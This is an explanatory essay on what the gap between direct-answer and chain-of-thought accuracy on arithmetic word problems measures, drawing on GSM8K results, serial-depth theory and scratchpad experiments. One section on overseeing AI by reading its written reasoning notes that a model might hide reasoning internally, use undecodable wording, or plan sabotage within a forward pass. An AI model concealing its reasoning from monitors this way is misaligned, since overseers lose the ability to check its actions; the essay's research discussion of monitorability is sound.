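# What the gap between direct-answer and chain-of-thought accuracy measures

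## The two scores and the difference between them

Researchers often test large language models on arithmetic word problems in two ways. *Direct-answer accuracy* is the share of problems a model gets right when it must give the final answer without writing any steps. *Chain-of-thought accuracy* is the share of the same problems it gets right when it writes out its steps first. *The gap* is chain-of-thought accuracy minus direct-answer accuracy, in percentage points. On school arithmetic the gap is usually positive, and for small models it often exceeds 50 points.

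The gap is easier to compute than to interpret. It may reflect the limit of what a model can compute before it writes, how much written steps help, or how the tester phrased the question. Which of these it measures has some practical importance. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, lists reading written reasoning among the ways companies check on their AI agents, and this check is less useful the more a model can work out without writing.

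### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Models handle text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the number 1854, which takes two tokens, "185" and "4". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and these lists, called activations, pass up through a stack of layers. Each layer, which Raschka calls a transformer block in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward module then works on each position separately. The model picks the next token from the output of the top layer. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and it produces one output token.

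Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model often used in this literature, has 28 layers, and Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 (Kurtulush, 2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*). The layers run in a fixed order, and each can use only what the layers below it have produced. This matters when a computation has *dependent steps*, where one operation needs the result of another. *Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that a computation contains or that a network can carry out. A 28-layer model gets 28 layers per pass whether the problem has two dependent steps or eight. *Latent computation* is anything the model works out inside those layers without writing it as text.

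Each token the model writes joins the input, and the model then runs all its layers again. In these later passes, it can look up what it has already written. Intermediate results that a model keeps this way are its *written working memory*.

A model's layer count is now a slightly unreliable guide to its depth, because some models run the same layers more than once in a single pass. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its activations through 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications. The press has reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does something similar, which Raschka considers highly likely but unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

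### One problem, answered both ways

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and 16 people share them equally. Finding how many cookies each person eats takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

Suppose the model must answer immediately, so the next token after the question has to be "6". The numbers 8 and 96 never appear in the text. If the model uses them, they exist only as patterns in its activations, and it must complete three dependent steps in a single pass. The layers that compute 96 must come after those that compute 8, and the layers that divide must come after both. A correct "6" doesn't show whether the model took these steps. It might instead combine the arithmetic (three quarters of a cookie per dozen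 per person, times eight), partly remember a similar problem, or guess, since the answers to children's cookie problems tend to be small whole numbers.

When the model can write out its steps, it produces "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", and the 8 becomes part of the input for later passes. One pass can then multiply 8 by 12 and write 96, and a later one can divide 96 by 16, so no pass has to do more than one of the three operations. But Cobbe and colleagues observe that a model generating a solution has no mechanism for correcting its errors, so one early mistake can ruin everything after it.

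Writing out the steps also takes much more computation. On problems like this one, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, counted an average of 248 tokens per problem for Qwen-2.5-7B and 179 for Llama-3.1-8B, against about one for a direct answer. The comparison is therefore between one forward pass and about two hundred. Sprague and colleagues object to this mismatch throughout the literature and say that a fair comparison would match the computation, for instance by pooling direct answers to several prompts. Pooling would match the amount of computation but not its serial depth, since each pooled answer still comes from a shallow computation. Kurtulush concedes that the usual design cannot separate amount from depth, because an ordinary model can get more serial computation only by emitting more tokens.

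### GSM8K and how testers set up the two conditions

The cookie problem comes from GSM8K, the benchmark that supplies most of the evidence about the gap. Cobbe and colleagues released it in 2021 with about 8,500 grade-school problems, some 7,500 of them for training and the rest for testing. They hired people to write the problems instead of scraping them from the web. Each problem takes between 2 and 8 steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The dataset suits the question well because the problems require only elementary knowledge, a blind guess will rarely match the numerical answer, and the written solutions show roughly how many steps each problem needs. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so the practical maximum score is a little under 100%. They also ran an early version of the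 comparison, in which accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they fine-tuned a model to skip the steps.

In the simplest design, used by Mehrafarin and Konstas, the model gets the same question twice and only the system instruction changes. One version asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the other asks for the final number with no steps shown. A program then finds the answer in each reply and compares it with the correct one. Kurtulush also limits the length of replies on GSM8K, to 32 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for answers with steps. As Kurtulush acknowledges, 32 tokens still allow up to 32 forward passes, so the limit prevents long written reasoning but leaves room for a short equation.

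Other testers do more to keep the model from reasoning before it answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, showed the model ten example problems with immediate answers, and on Anthropic's models also began the reply with "Answer:", so the number had to come next. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they reply, need a further check. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told the model to give its final answer on the "very first token" and then confirmed that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample.

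These precautions are necessary because current models write out reasoning steps unless prevented. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 do so by default on reasoning problems. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) measures this, though in diffusion language models, which do not have to generate text from left to right. On 250 GSM8K questions, when the prompt asked for only the answer, the replies had a median length of 4 tokens and none contained reasoning. When the prompt specified just the wording of the last sentence, 96.4% of replies contained reasoning and the median length was 277 tokens, almost as long as when the prompt asked for steps.

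Such details apparently matter little for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K. Mehrafarin and Konstas found 20% accuracy with direct answers and 90% with chain of thought, a gap of 70 points, and Kurtulush found a gap of 68. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mehrafarin and Konstas report 9% and 85%, a gap of 76 points, while Kurtulush reports 13.8% and 73.6%, a gap of about 60. One study used all 1,319 test problems and the other used 800 of them. The prompts also differ, and Kurtulush excludes unreadable replies from the scores, while Mehrafarin and Konstas count them as wrong. Neither paper's data are enough to determine which of these differences caused the disagreement. A gap from a single study is probably accurate only to within ten or fifteen points, and comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between two.

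### The gap as a difference and as a count

The definition is a subtraction:

gap = chain-of-thought accuracy − direct-answer accuracy

Since both scores come from the same items, there is another way to write it. Some items come out right in both conditions, and they add equally to both scores, so they cancel. The items that are wrong in both conditions add nothing to either. Only the items that change are left:

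gap = (items right only with steps − items right only without) ÷ all items

The second form is more informative, because a difference of zero can come from no changes or from many. Kurtulush gave Qwen-2.5-7B 800 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It scored 90.5% directly and 90.5% with steps. Yet 39 questions were right only with steps and another 39 were right only without. The remaining cells follow by arithmetic, since 90.5% of 800 is 724:

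| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-2.5-7B | Right without steps | Wrong without steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right with steps | 685 | 39 |
| Wrong with steps | 39 | 37 |

So the outcome changed on 78 questions, nearly one in ten, and the gap is (39 − 39) ÷ 800 = 0. The zero gap doesn't show that the written steps had no effect, but they may not have caused all 78 changes. A model that is unsure between two options may switch after any change of wording, and on multiple-choice questions some switches are correct by luck. A second direct prompt, worded differently, would show how many answers change without written steps.

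Kurtulush uses McNemar's exact test, which leaves out the items that had the same result both ways and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly. For 39 against 39, the p-value is 1.00. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, the same model had 80 against 44, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than twice in a thousand tries. On GSM8K, the great majority of the changes favour written steps, so the plain difference between the two scores loses little information.

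The two forms agree exactly only if both scores cover the same items. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, the counts of 61 and 38 give 2.9 points, but the published difference is 3.3. The dropped replies probably explain the mismatch.

### Points, ratios and errors removed

Percentage points are one unit among several, and the choice can reverse a comparison between models. These are the GSM8K results from Kurtulush, with two further units worked out from them:

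| Model | Direct | With steps | Gap in points | Ratio of the scores | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 59.9 | 5.3 | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 68.0 | 3.9 | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 53.9 | 2.4 | 90% |

The last column is the gap divided by the direct-answer error rate. Qwen-2.5-7B gets 76.9% of the problems wrong directly and 8.9% wrong with steps, so writing steps removes 68.0 of the 76.9 points, or 88%. For Qwen-2.5-32B it removes 53.9 of 60.1, or 90%. These are net figures, because a few problems go from right to wrong with steps. All three columns come from the same six scores, but written steps matter most to Qwen-2.5-7B by the gap, to Llama by the ratio, and narrowly to Qwen-2.5-32B by the share of errors removed.

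On these figures, the 14-point fall in the gap from the smaller Qwen to the larger one therefore doesn't mean that steps became less effective. The larger model makes fewer errors when answering directly, and steps fix about the same fraction of them. The gap can never exceed 100 minus direct-answer accuracy, so it has to shrink as direct answers approach the *ceiling*, the point at which a score is so near 100% that it can hardly rise further. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra directly answers 97% of the 1,205 problems in the maths benchmark gsm1k, which leaves room for a gap of at most 3 points. The fraction of errors removed is also unreliable at that level, because a handful of faulty problems could make up much of the remaining error.

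Greenblatt runs into the same problem when comparing gains across models. Two models solve different subsets of the problems, and the mix of difficulty in a test is somewhat arbitrary, so a 10% improvement for one may mean something quite different for another. Greenblatt proposes measuring in human time instead. The *no-CoT time horizon* is how long humans take to solve problems that a model answers correctly half the time without writing steps. Doubling it might mean about the same amount of progress wherever a model starts. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times used in that work.

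### Three views of the gap

On one view, the gap shows the limit of what a model can compute before it writes. Kurtulush defends this view, arguing that a computation too deep for one forward pass has to go into the text, and traces the idea to Nye and colleagues, who introduced the written scratchpad for language models. If this view is right, the gap should widen as problems require more steps that depend on earlier ones. Rewording the prompt should hardly change the gap if the model still cannot write out its steps, and a model with more serial depth should have a smaller gap on the same problems.

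Another view is that the gap measures what the written steps add. Sprague and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of chain of thought to carrying out the computation rather than planning it. If so, the gap should grow with the number of intermediate results a problem requires, whether or not they depend on one another. It should also change when prompts change what the steps contain, and it should grow when a model learns to write better steps, even if its direct answers do not change.

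The remaining view is that the gap depends on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through the prompt, examples, format or a small internal change. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an example in which asking a model to explain its answer produces step-by-step text and raises accuracy. Accuracy may fall when an instruction forbids what a model has learned to do. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 scored 2% on maths directly and 96% with steps. At judging whether a text was positive or negative, where guessing would score about 50%, it scored 3% directly and 79% with steps. The paper reports 0% with each of three forms of the direct prompt and concludes that the model cannot answer without its steps. A score that far below chance looks more like a problem with the replies than with the model's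 ability to judge the text. If elicitation explains the gap, the gap should vary a good deal between prompts for the same model and problems, the number of steps should matter little once the prompt is right, and differences between models should follow how their developers trained them to reply more closely than how many layers they have.

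## First view: the gap shows the limit of computation without writing

Suppose a network has L layers and uses s of them for each dependent step. It can then complete at most L/s steps before it has to answer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so if each arithmetic step took seven, the model could do four in a row. A five-step problem would need 35 layers, seven more than the model has, and rewording the question would not change that. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers and could do nine such steps.

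Writing out the steps avoids this limit because each written result gives the model a new pass through all its layers. Each pass needs only seven layers for its step, so the same model could solve a problem with five steps or fifty, as long as it made no mistakes. On this view, the gap consists of the problems that need more than L/s steps.

Real networks probably need some of the bottom layers to process the question and some of the top layers to select a token, and dividing 96 by 16 may take more layers than multiplying 4 by 2. Direct-answer accuracy should therefore fall gradually as problems get longer.

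The formula also covers only steps that have to happen in order, and a written solution can include more steps than that. The written solution to the cookie problem has three steps, but a network could do it in two by computing 4 × 2 = 8 and 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 at the same time and then multiplying the results. Adding eight prices takes seven additions on paper, but a network that adds them in pairs needs only three rounds. Other problems can't be shortened this way. To find the phone number of the manager of a report's author, you need the author's name before you can look up the manager, and the manager's name before you can look up the number.

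### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Under that condition, a transformer that answers directly can't solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length, however it is trained.

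Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, apply this to arithmetic expressions such as (3 + 4) × (6 − 1). They prove that evaluating these expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC1, the class that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is some length at which no network within those limits can evaluate every expression correctly. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, where results wrap round like the hours on a clock, so each number fits in one token.

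A transformer with only five layers and a fixed width can solve arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out its steps, doing one operation at a time and copying the rest. Feng and colleagues attribute this advantage over direct answers to greater effective depth. Each written token feeds into later passes, so the computation gets deeper as the text gets longer. They stress that direct answers are hard because the work splits poorly into parallel parts, not because of the total amount of arithmetic.

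How much a model writes matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal work out what a transformer can solve with different numbers of written tokens:

| Written tokens, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more |
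| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

They know of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of tokens helps. The limits in the table apply to ordinary transformers, but the claim that writing adds power depends on unproved conjectures that these classes differ. The constructions also assume an idealised form of attention, with weight spread evenly over the selected positions, and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation.

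Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show more directly how written tokens extend what a transformer can compute. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, they prove that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, one for each gate. At each token, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, the feedforward module computes the output, and the model writes it down. The next pass reads the written value at its first layer, so it can use all its layers to compute the next gate. The network needs only a fixed number of bits per number, and its width grows with the logarithm of the input length. But the proof allows a different network for every input length, and it doesn't show that training would find any of them.

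Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects, a task that probably lies outside TC0. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Training on written steps also gives a model more information, so the researchers trained another version on the same intermediate results without letting it write them before it answered. Models that wrote the steps still did much better, especially when the networks were shallow, which suggests that the extra training information wasn't the main advantage.

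Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid the unproved conjectures. Their task resembles the phone-number example: the prompt contains L tables and a query, and each look-up needs the result of the previous one. Let H be the number of attention heads in a layer, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number. They prove that a transformer with L layers can't do L look-ups whenever

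H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt and L is very small compared with n. A small network with one more layer can do the task, and so can a one-layer network that writes down each result. The proof depends on the fact that these models read from left to right. The query comes after the tables, so the positions that hold the tables can't use it to do any look-ups early. If every position could see the whole prompt, about log L layers would be enough.

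These proofs show that a network can't be right on every input, but it might still be right on nearly all of them and so score well on a benchmark, which measures average accuracy. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on that average. If a model's written steps are replaced with text that doesn't depend on them, its accuracy can't exceed the best that a fixed-depth circuit could achieve, regardless of training. They then test a task for which that best accuracy is known, combining a list of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. For long lists, no fixed-depth circuit does noticeably better than guessing, which scores 1.67%. Small transformers that wrote their steps scored 100% on lists of up to 128 rearrangements, and between 1.5% and 1.9% when the researchers erased the steps.

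The same experiments give a measured version of L/s. Without writing, a two-layer network could keep track of about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. These counts are much higher than the toy formula suggests, presumably because a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in parallel, as with the prices above. The count rises almost fourfold each time the number of layers doubles, but it stays about the same however long the list is. Training on the correct running result at every position didn't remove the limit.

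### Counting depth in real models

The theorems cover whole families of networks and don't give a figure for any particular one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a figure for individual networks called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable result and the next. In an ordinary language model the readable results are the tokens, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

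They count simple operations instead of layers because it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new design. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n operations, rounded up, because pairs of numbers can be added at the same time. By this count, Google's open model Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490, and Gemma 3 27B has at most 11,662. The true depths might be lower, since the same computation could perhaps be arranged in a shallower way.

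Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a looser rule, under which any function of two 32-bit values is one operation, and their bound for Gemma 3 1B is only 1,954. The number therefore means little on its own, and they suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

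depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is now the quantity of numbers that represent each token, S is the length of the text, and both logarithms round up. The number of layers matters far more than the width, because doubling d adds only four operations per layer. The table applies the formula to the three models that Kurtulush tested, for a text of 1,024 tokens, which is ample for a GSM8K question:

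| Model | Layers | Numbers per token | Approximate depth | Direct-answer accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 2,100 | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 2,400 | 13.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 5,120 | 5,056 | 39.9% |

The larger Qwen is about 2.4 times as deep as the smaller one and answers more problems directly. That fits the view, but the larger model also has several times as many parameters, so depth may not be the cause. Llama fits badly because it is deeper than the smaller Qwen and does much worse. Kurtulush suggests that a detail of Llama's attention may be responsible, but a difference in training would explain the result equally well. From three models, we can conclude only that depth alone doesn't predict the direct score.

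Depth measures how much sequential computation a network has room for, and some of that computation may be useless for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case. It repeats a normalisation many times in every layer, and these repetitions account for about 12,200 of the operations in its depth, but each one works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. Depth also depends heavily on which intermediate results are treated as readable. DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole block of text over many rounds, has a bound of 608,016 if its intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

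### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use serial depth to argue that people can oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning. Difficult tasks need working memory, and in a transformer the result of a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the written text at some point. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write by predicting human text.

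The claim about the layers follows from the architecture if the model has no other route back to its early layers. The claim about understanding is an observation about current models, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could start using words in ways people can't decode. They also accept that some harmful actions may need little reasoning, and that a model might write out the harmless parts of its reasoning and do the rest internally.

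It is less clear how many real tasks are hard enough for the argument to apply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning several moves ahead when the outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve the general form of this problem. Serious sabotage would plausibly need such planning, but a circuit that can't solve the general problem might still find a particular plan.

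Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, where a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, and propensity, where it could but tends to write anyway. Direct-answer tests help separate the two. When Qwen-2.5-7B answers a science question correctly both with and without written steps, it writes the steps out of propensity and might stop under different training. On the view in this section, the questions it gets right only with steps are mostly cases of necessity, and the gap approximates their share. If a better prompt would let the model answer some of them directly, the gap overstates how many need written steps.

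### Word problems are too short for the theorems

The main objection is that the theorems concern problems that grow without limit, while GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps to solve. Feng and colleagues prove that for any given network, some expressions are too long to evaluate directly, but they don't say how long, and the length might exceed that of any expression in a benchmark. For a fixed set of short problems, there is always some network that can answer them all directly, since a large enough network could store the answers in a table.

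Chen and colleagues do give a formula, so it is possible to check when it applies. Solving their condition for the prompt length gives

n = (H × d × p)^(2^(4L))

Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 heads of dimension 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, so H × d × p is 57,344. With 28 layers, the exponent is 2^112, or about 5 × 10^33. Kurtulush calculates that the theorem starts to apply at a prompt of about 10^(10^34) tokens, whereas the benchmark prompts have a few hundred or a few thousand. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the required length is far greater. Even for a single-layer network of the same width as Qwen-2.5-7B, the theorem would apply only from about 10^76 tokens. Kurtulush registered the study's hypotheses as predictions from this theorem, but now treats the theorem only as motivation for them.

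The positive half of the theorem also fits this view poorly. If L + 1 layers are enough for L look-ups, then nine layers are enough for eight, and Qwen-2.5-7B has 28. Word problems need arithmetic as well as look-ups, and the network has to work out from the wording which numbers to combine, so each step may well take more than one layer. But the theory doesn't show that eight steps are too many for 28 layers, and neither do the experiments by He and colleagues, in which a four-layer network kept track of about 30 steps.

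### A limit on what the layers have learned

Defenders of the view can answer that the limit lies in what training has taught the layers to do. The theorems concern whether any setting of a network's weights would solve a problem, but training may fail to find one. For example, one task from He and colleagues has a known solution of fixed depth, so a transformer could in principle get every list right without writing. Their four-layer networks reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128 elements. They had learned the part of the task that comes down to counting and guessed the rest.

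Human text usually gives the steps of a calculation before its answer, so a model gets much more practice at single steps than at doing five of them without writing them out. A layer that has learned to multiply two numbers in the text may be unable to multiply two numbers that exist only as activations. If so, Qwen-2.5-7B might manage only two or three dependent steps even though its 28 layers have room for many more. This would also explain how Llama can do worse than Qwen despite having more layers.

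Kurtulush offers two kinds of evidence that such a limit exists at ordinary lengths. First, direct-answer accuracy falls as problems need more steps, while chain-of-thought accuracy barely changes. Second, the gap persists on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. It was 65.4 points for Qwen-2.5-7B (68.0 on the original problems), 65.4 for Llama (59.9) and 59.8 for Qwen-2.5-32B (53.9). The gap therefore doesn't come from models remembering GSM8K solutions. Kurtulush concludes that the effect is architectural, but this goes too far, since a habit of working in steps learned in training would also survive a change of numbers.

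The reply answers the objection about length, but the view then loses most of its support from the theorems. A limit that follows from the architecture would hold for every prompt and every training method, whereas a limit left by training can move when the training changes, even if the number of layers stays the same. A limit of the second kind is also harder to distinguish from poor elicitation, since the layers may have learned to do a calculation that the direct-answer prompt fails to bring out.

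Sheffield and colleagues point out a difficulty with trying to settle this by training a model to give direct answers and measuring how far it improves. With too little training, a low score may mean only that the model isn't using an ability it has, but a lot of training may give it new abilities. If the direct score rises after a small change, such as a different prompt, that is better evidence that the model already had the ability. If the improvement takes thousands of training examples, it shows what the architecture can learn to do, but very little about what the original model could do.

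## Second view: the gap shows what written steps add

The first view explains the gap through the lower of the two scores, but the gap also moves when the higher score does. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on GSM8K, and three of them are networks of the same shape, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token:

| Model | Direct | With steps | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9% | 29.6% | 22.7 |
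| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 59.2% | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 85.4% | 66.9 |

These models have about the same serial depth, yet the gap is three times as large for Llama 3.1 as for Llama 2. The newer model is 12 points better at direct answers, which alone would have narrowed the gap, but it is 56 points better with steps. On the second view, the gap measures how much a model gains from the steps it writes, which depends on how well it writes them.

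The gap can be negative. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. LaMDA 8B, a Google model, scored 3.2% on GSM8K when answering directly and 1.6% when writing out steps. A limit on what a model can compute before it writes can't explain this drop.

Written steps can also help with a problem that the model can solve without them. Suppose a model answers a two-step problem correctly in six of ten direct attempts and in nine of ten with steps. The whole computation evidently fits into one forward pass, since the model often completes it directly, so the 30-point gap on this problem reflects greater reliability rather than a new ability.

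Defenders of the first view can reply that Llama 2 runs into the same limit as Llama 3.1 but fails many problems for other reasons, even when it writes out its steps. That is probably right, but then the gap shows the limit only for models that write out steps well enough to get past it.

### What a written step supplies

The most familiar benefit of written steps is that they serve as working memory. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason internally, describes attention heads that fetch interim results from the model's earlier output. Writing a result also rounds it to one definite number. Activations might represent 96 as something between 95 and 97, and the next layers would have to work with that imprecise value. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) expected this rounding to stop small errors from building up. However, a wrong number also becomes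 definite once it is written.

The extra forward passes are in principle a separate benefit from storage, because a model could run them while writing nothing useful. Written steps also split up the planning, since the model can count the cookies before deciding what to do about the 16 people.

A model might also notice its mistakes by rereading its written steps, but the evidence for this is weaker, at least for models not trained to check their work. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad preserves intermediate results but doesn't check the steps between them or keep alternative answers to compare. Rereading ought to catch a calculation slip, a misplaced number or a missing step, but when Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA 137B, they judged that 46% were almost correct, with only an error of this kind.

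Finally, writing steps is what the model has practised, since its training data usually gives the steps before the answer.

### The first scratchpads

Nye and colleagues attributed models' failures at procedures such as long addition to having to do everything in one forward pass. They left the network unchanged but had it write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model had to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then the answer. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits and also tested them on nine and ten digits. Without the scratchpad, even the largest model failed to learn the task and failed on the longer sums. With it, models above a certain size could add, and their performance on longer sums improved steadily with size.

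The gains were smaller on other tasks. When evaluating polynomials with four examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters scored 8.8% answering directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. A smaller model trained on the task went from 31.8% to 50.7%. For predicting the output of short artificial Python programs, the scratchpad listed each line as it ran and the value of every variable. Training on these traces gave 41.5% accuracy, compared with 20% for training on outputs alone.

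When the researchers moved to Python programs written by people, with only 374 training problems, the model scored 5% with the scratchpad and 10% with direct answers. They then added training data, including programs that the model itself had generated. This made the model considerably better at tracing programs but worse at predicting their output directly. The same network's gap was therefore negative or positive depending on how much it had practiced writing traces, which is evidence against treating the gap as a fixed limit.

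### Equations, dots and reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues got a similar benefit without any training, by putting eight worked solutions in the prompt. They then varied the solutions to find out which part of them helped. In one variation, the examples gave only an equation before the answer. In another, they gave a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation, to provide extra passes with no content. In the last, the reasoning came after the answer, in case reading and imitating worked solutions merely brought useful knowledge to the surface. These are the scores for LaMDA 137B on four sets of word problems:

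| What the model wrote | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |

Having the model write dots instead of reasoning steps did not improve accuracy, and neither did having it write the reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation before the answer produced most of the chain-of-thought gain on SVAMP and ASDiv and about half of it on MAWPS, where many problems take only one or two steps, but none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K questions were too hard for the model to turn into an equation without first working through them in ordinary sentences.

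Their example is a little awkward. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis game and 25% more in the next 20, and the question is how many he scores in total. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. It misread the question and also got the sum wrong, since its equation comes to 9, which happens to be the right answer.

LaMDA is a weak test case because it solved only one GSM8K problem in seven even with steps. Wei and colleagues ran the same variations on the much stronger PaLM 540B and drew the same conclusions. The wording of the examples also mattered. LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K with example solutions written by three different people, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. All of these beat answering directly. If the gap shows what written steps add, we should expect some variation, because different examples lead the model to write different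 steps.

### Worked examples with bad logic

If the written steps matter, giving a model examples with invalid reasoning should lower its accuracy. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, on 800 GSM8K problems. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, leaving 39. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to reach 39.

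The model scored 15.4% when the examples contained only answers, 48.5% when they included valid steps and 39.5% when they included invalid ones. Wang and colleagues describe the result with invalid steps as more than 80% of the performance with valid ones. That is correct for the scores, but invalid steps produced 73% of the gain over direct answers. The nine-point difference is also a net figure, since the model solved 134 problems only with the valid examples and 62 only with the invalid ones.

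The model didn't copy the bad logic, though. Its solutions looked much like those it wrote after valid examples, and when it got the answer right, its steps were nearly always sound. But when the examples solved a different problem from the one in their question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the score for direct answers. In 15 of the 20 solutions that Wang and colleagues read from this condition, the model also solved a different problem from the one it was asked, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or buses and passengers. They suspect that these subjects are common in the mathematical text it learned from.

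They also measured what share of the necessary intermediate numbers appeared in the model's solutions. It was 43.9% after valid examples, 39.8% after invalid ones and 9.6% after irrelevant ones, and across all eight kinds of example it mostly rose and fell with accuracy. This fits the second view well, although a model that understands a problem will both write the right numbers and get the right answer, so writing the numbers may not be what causes the right answer.

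Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were especially difficult for earlier models. They could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. On average it did best with valid examples, slightly worse with invalid ones and worst with answers alone. While preparing the examples, they found that three of the published "valid" ones contained mistakes. One changes −41 to −61 without explanation, then multiplies −61 by −3 to get 123.

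Both studies changed the examples in the prompt, not the steps the model wrote, so they don't show that a model can reason badly and still reach the right answer. They suggest that the examples mainly tell the model what kind of text to produce. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason in steps during training, and that the examples draw this out. This favours the elicitation view, but the examples draw out a habit of writing useful steps.

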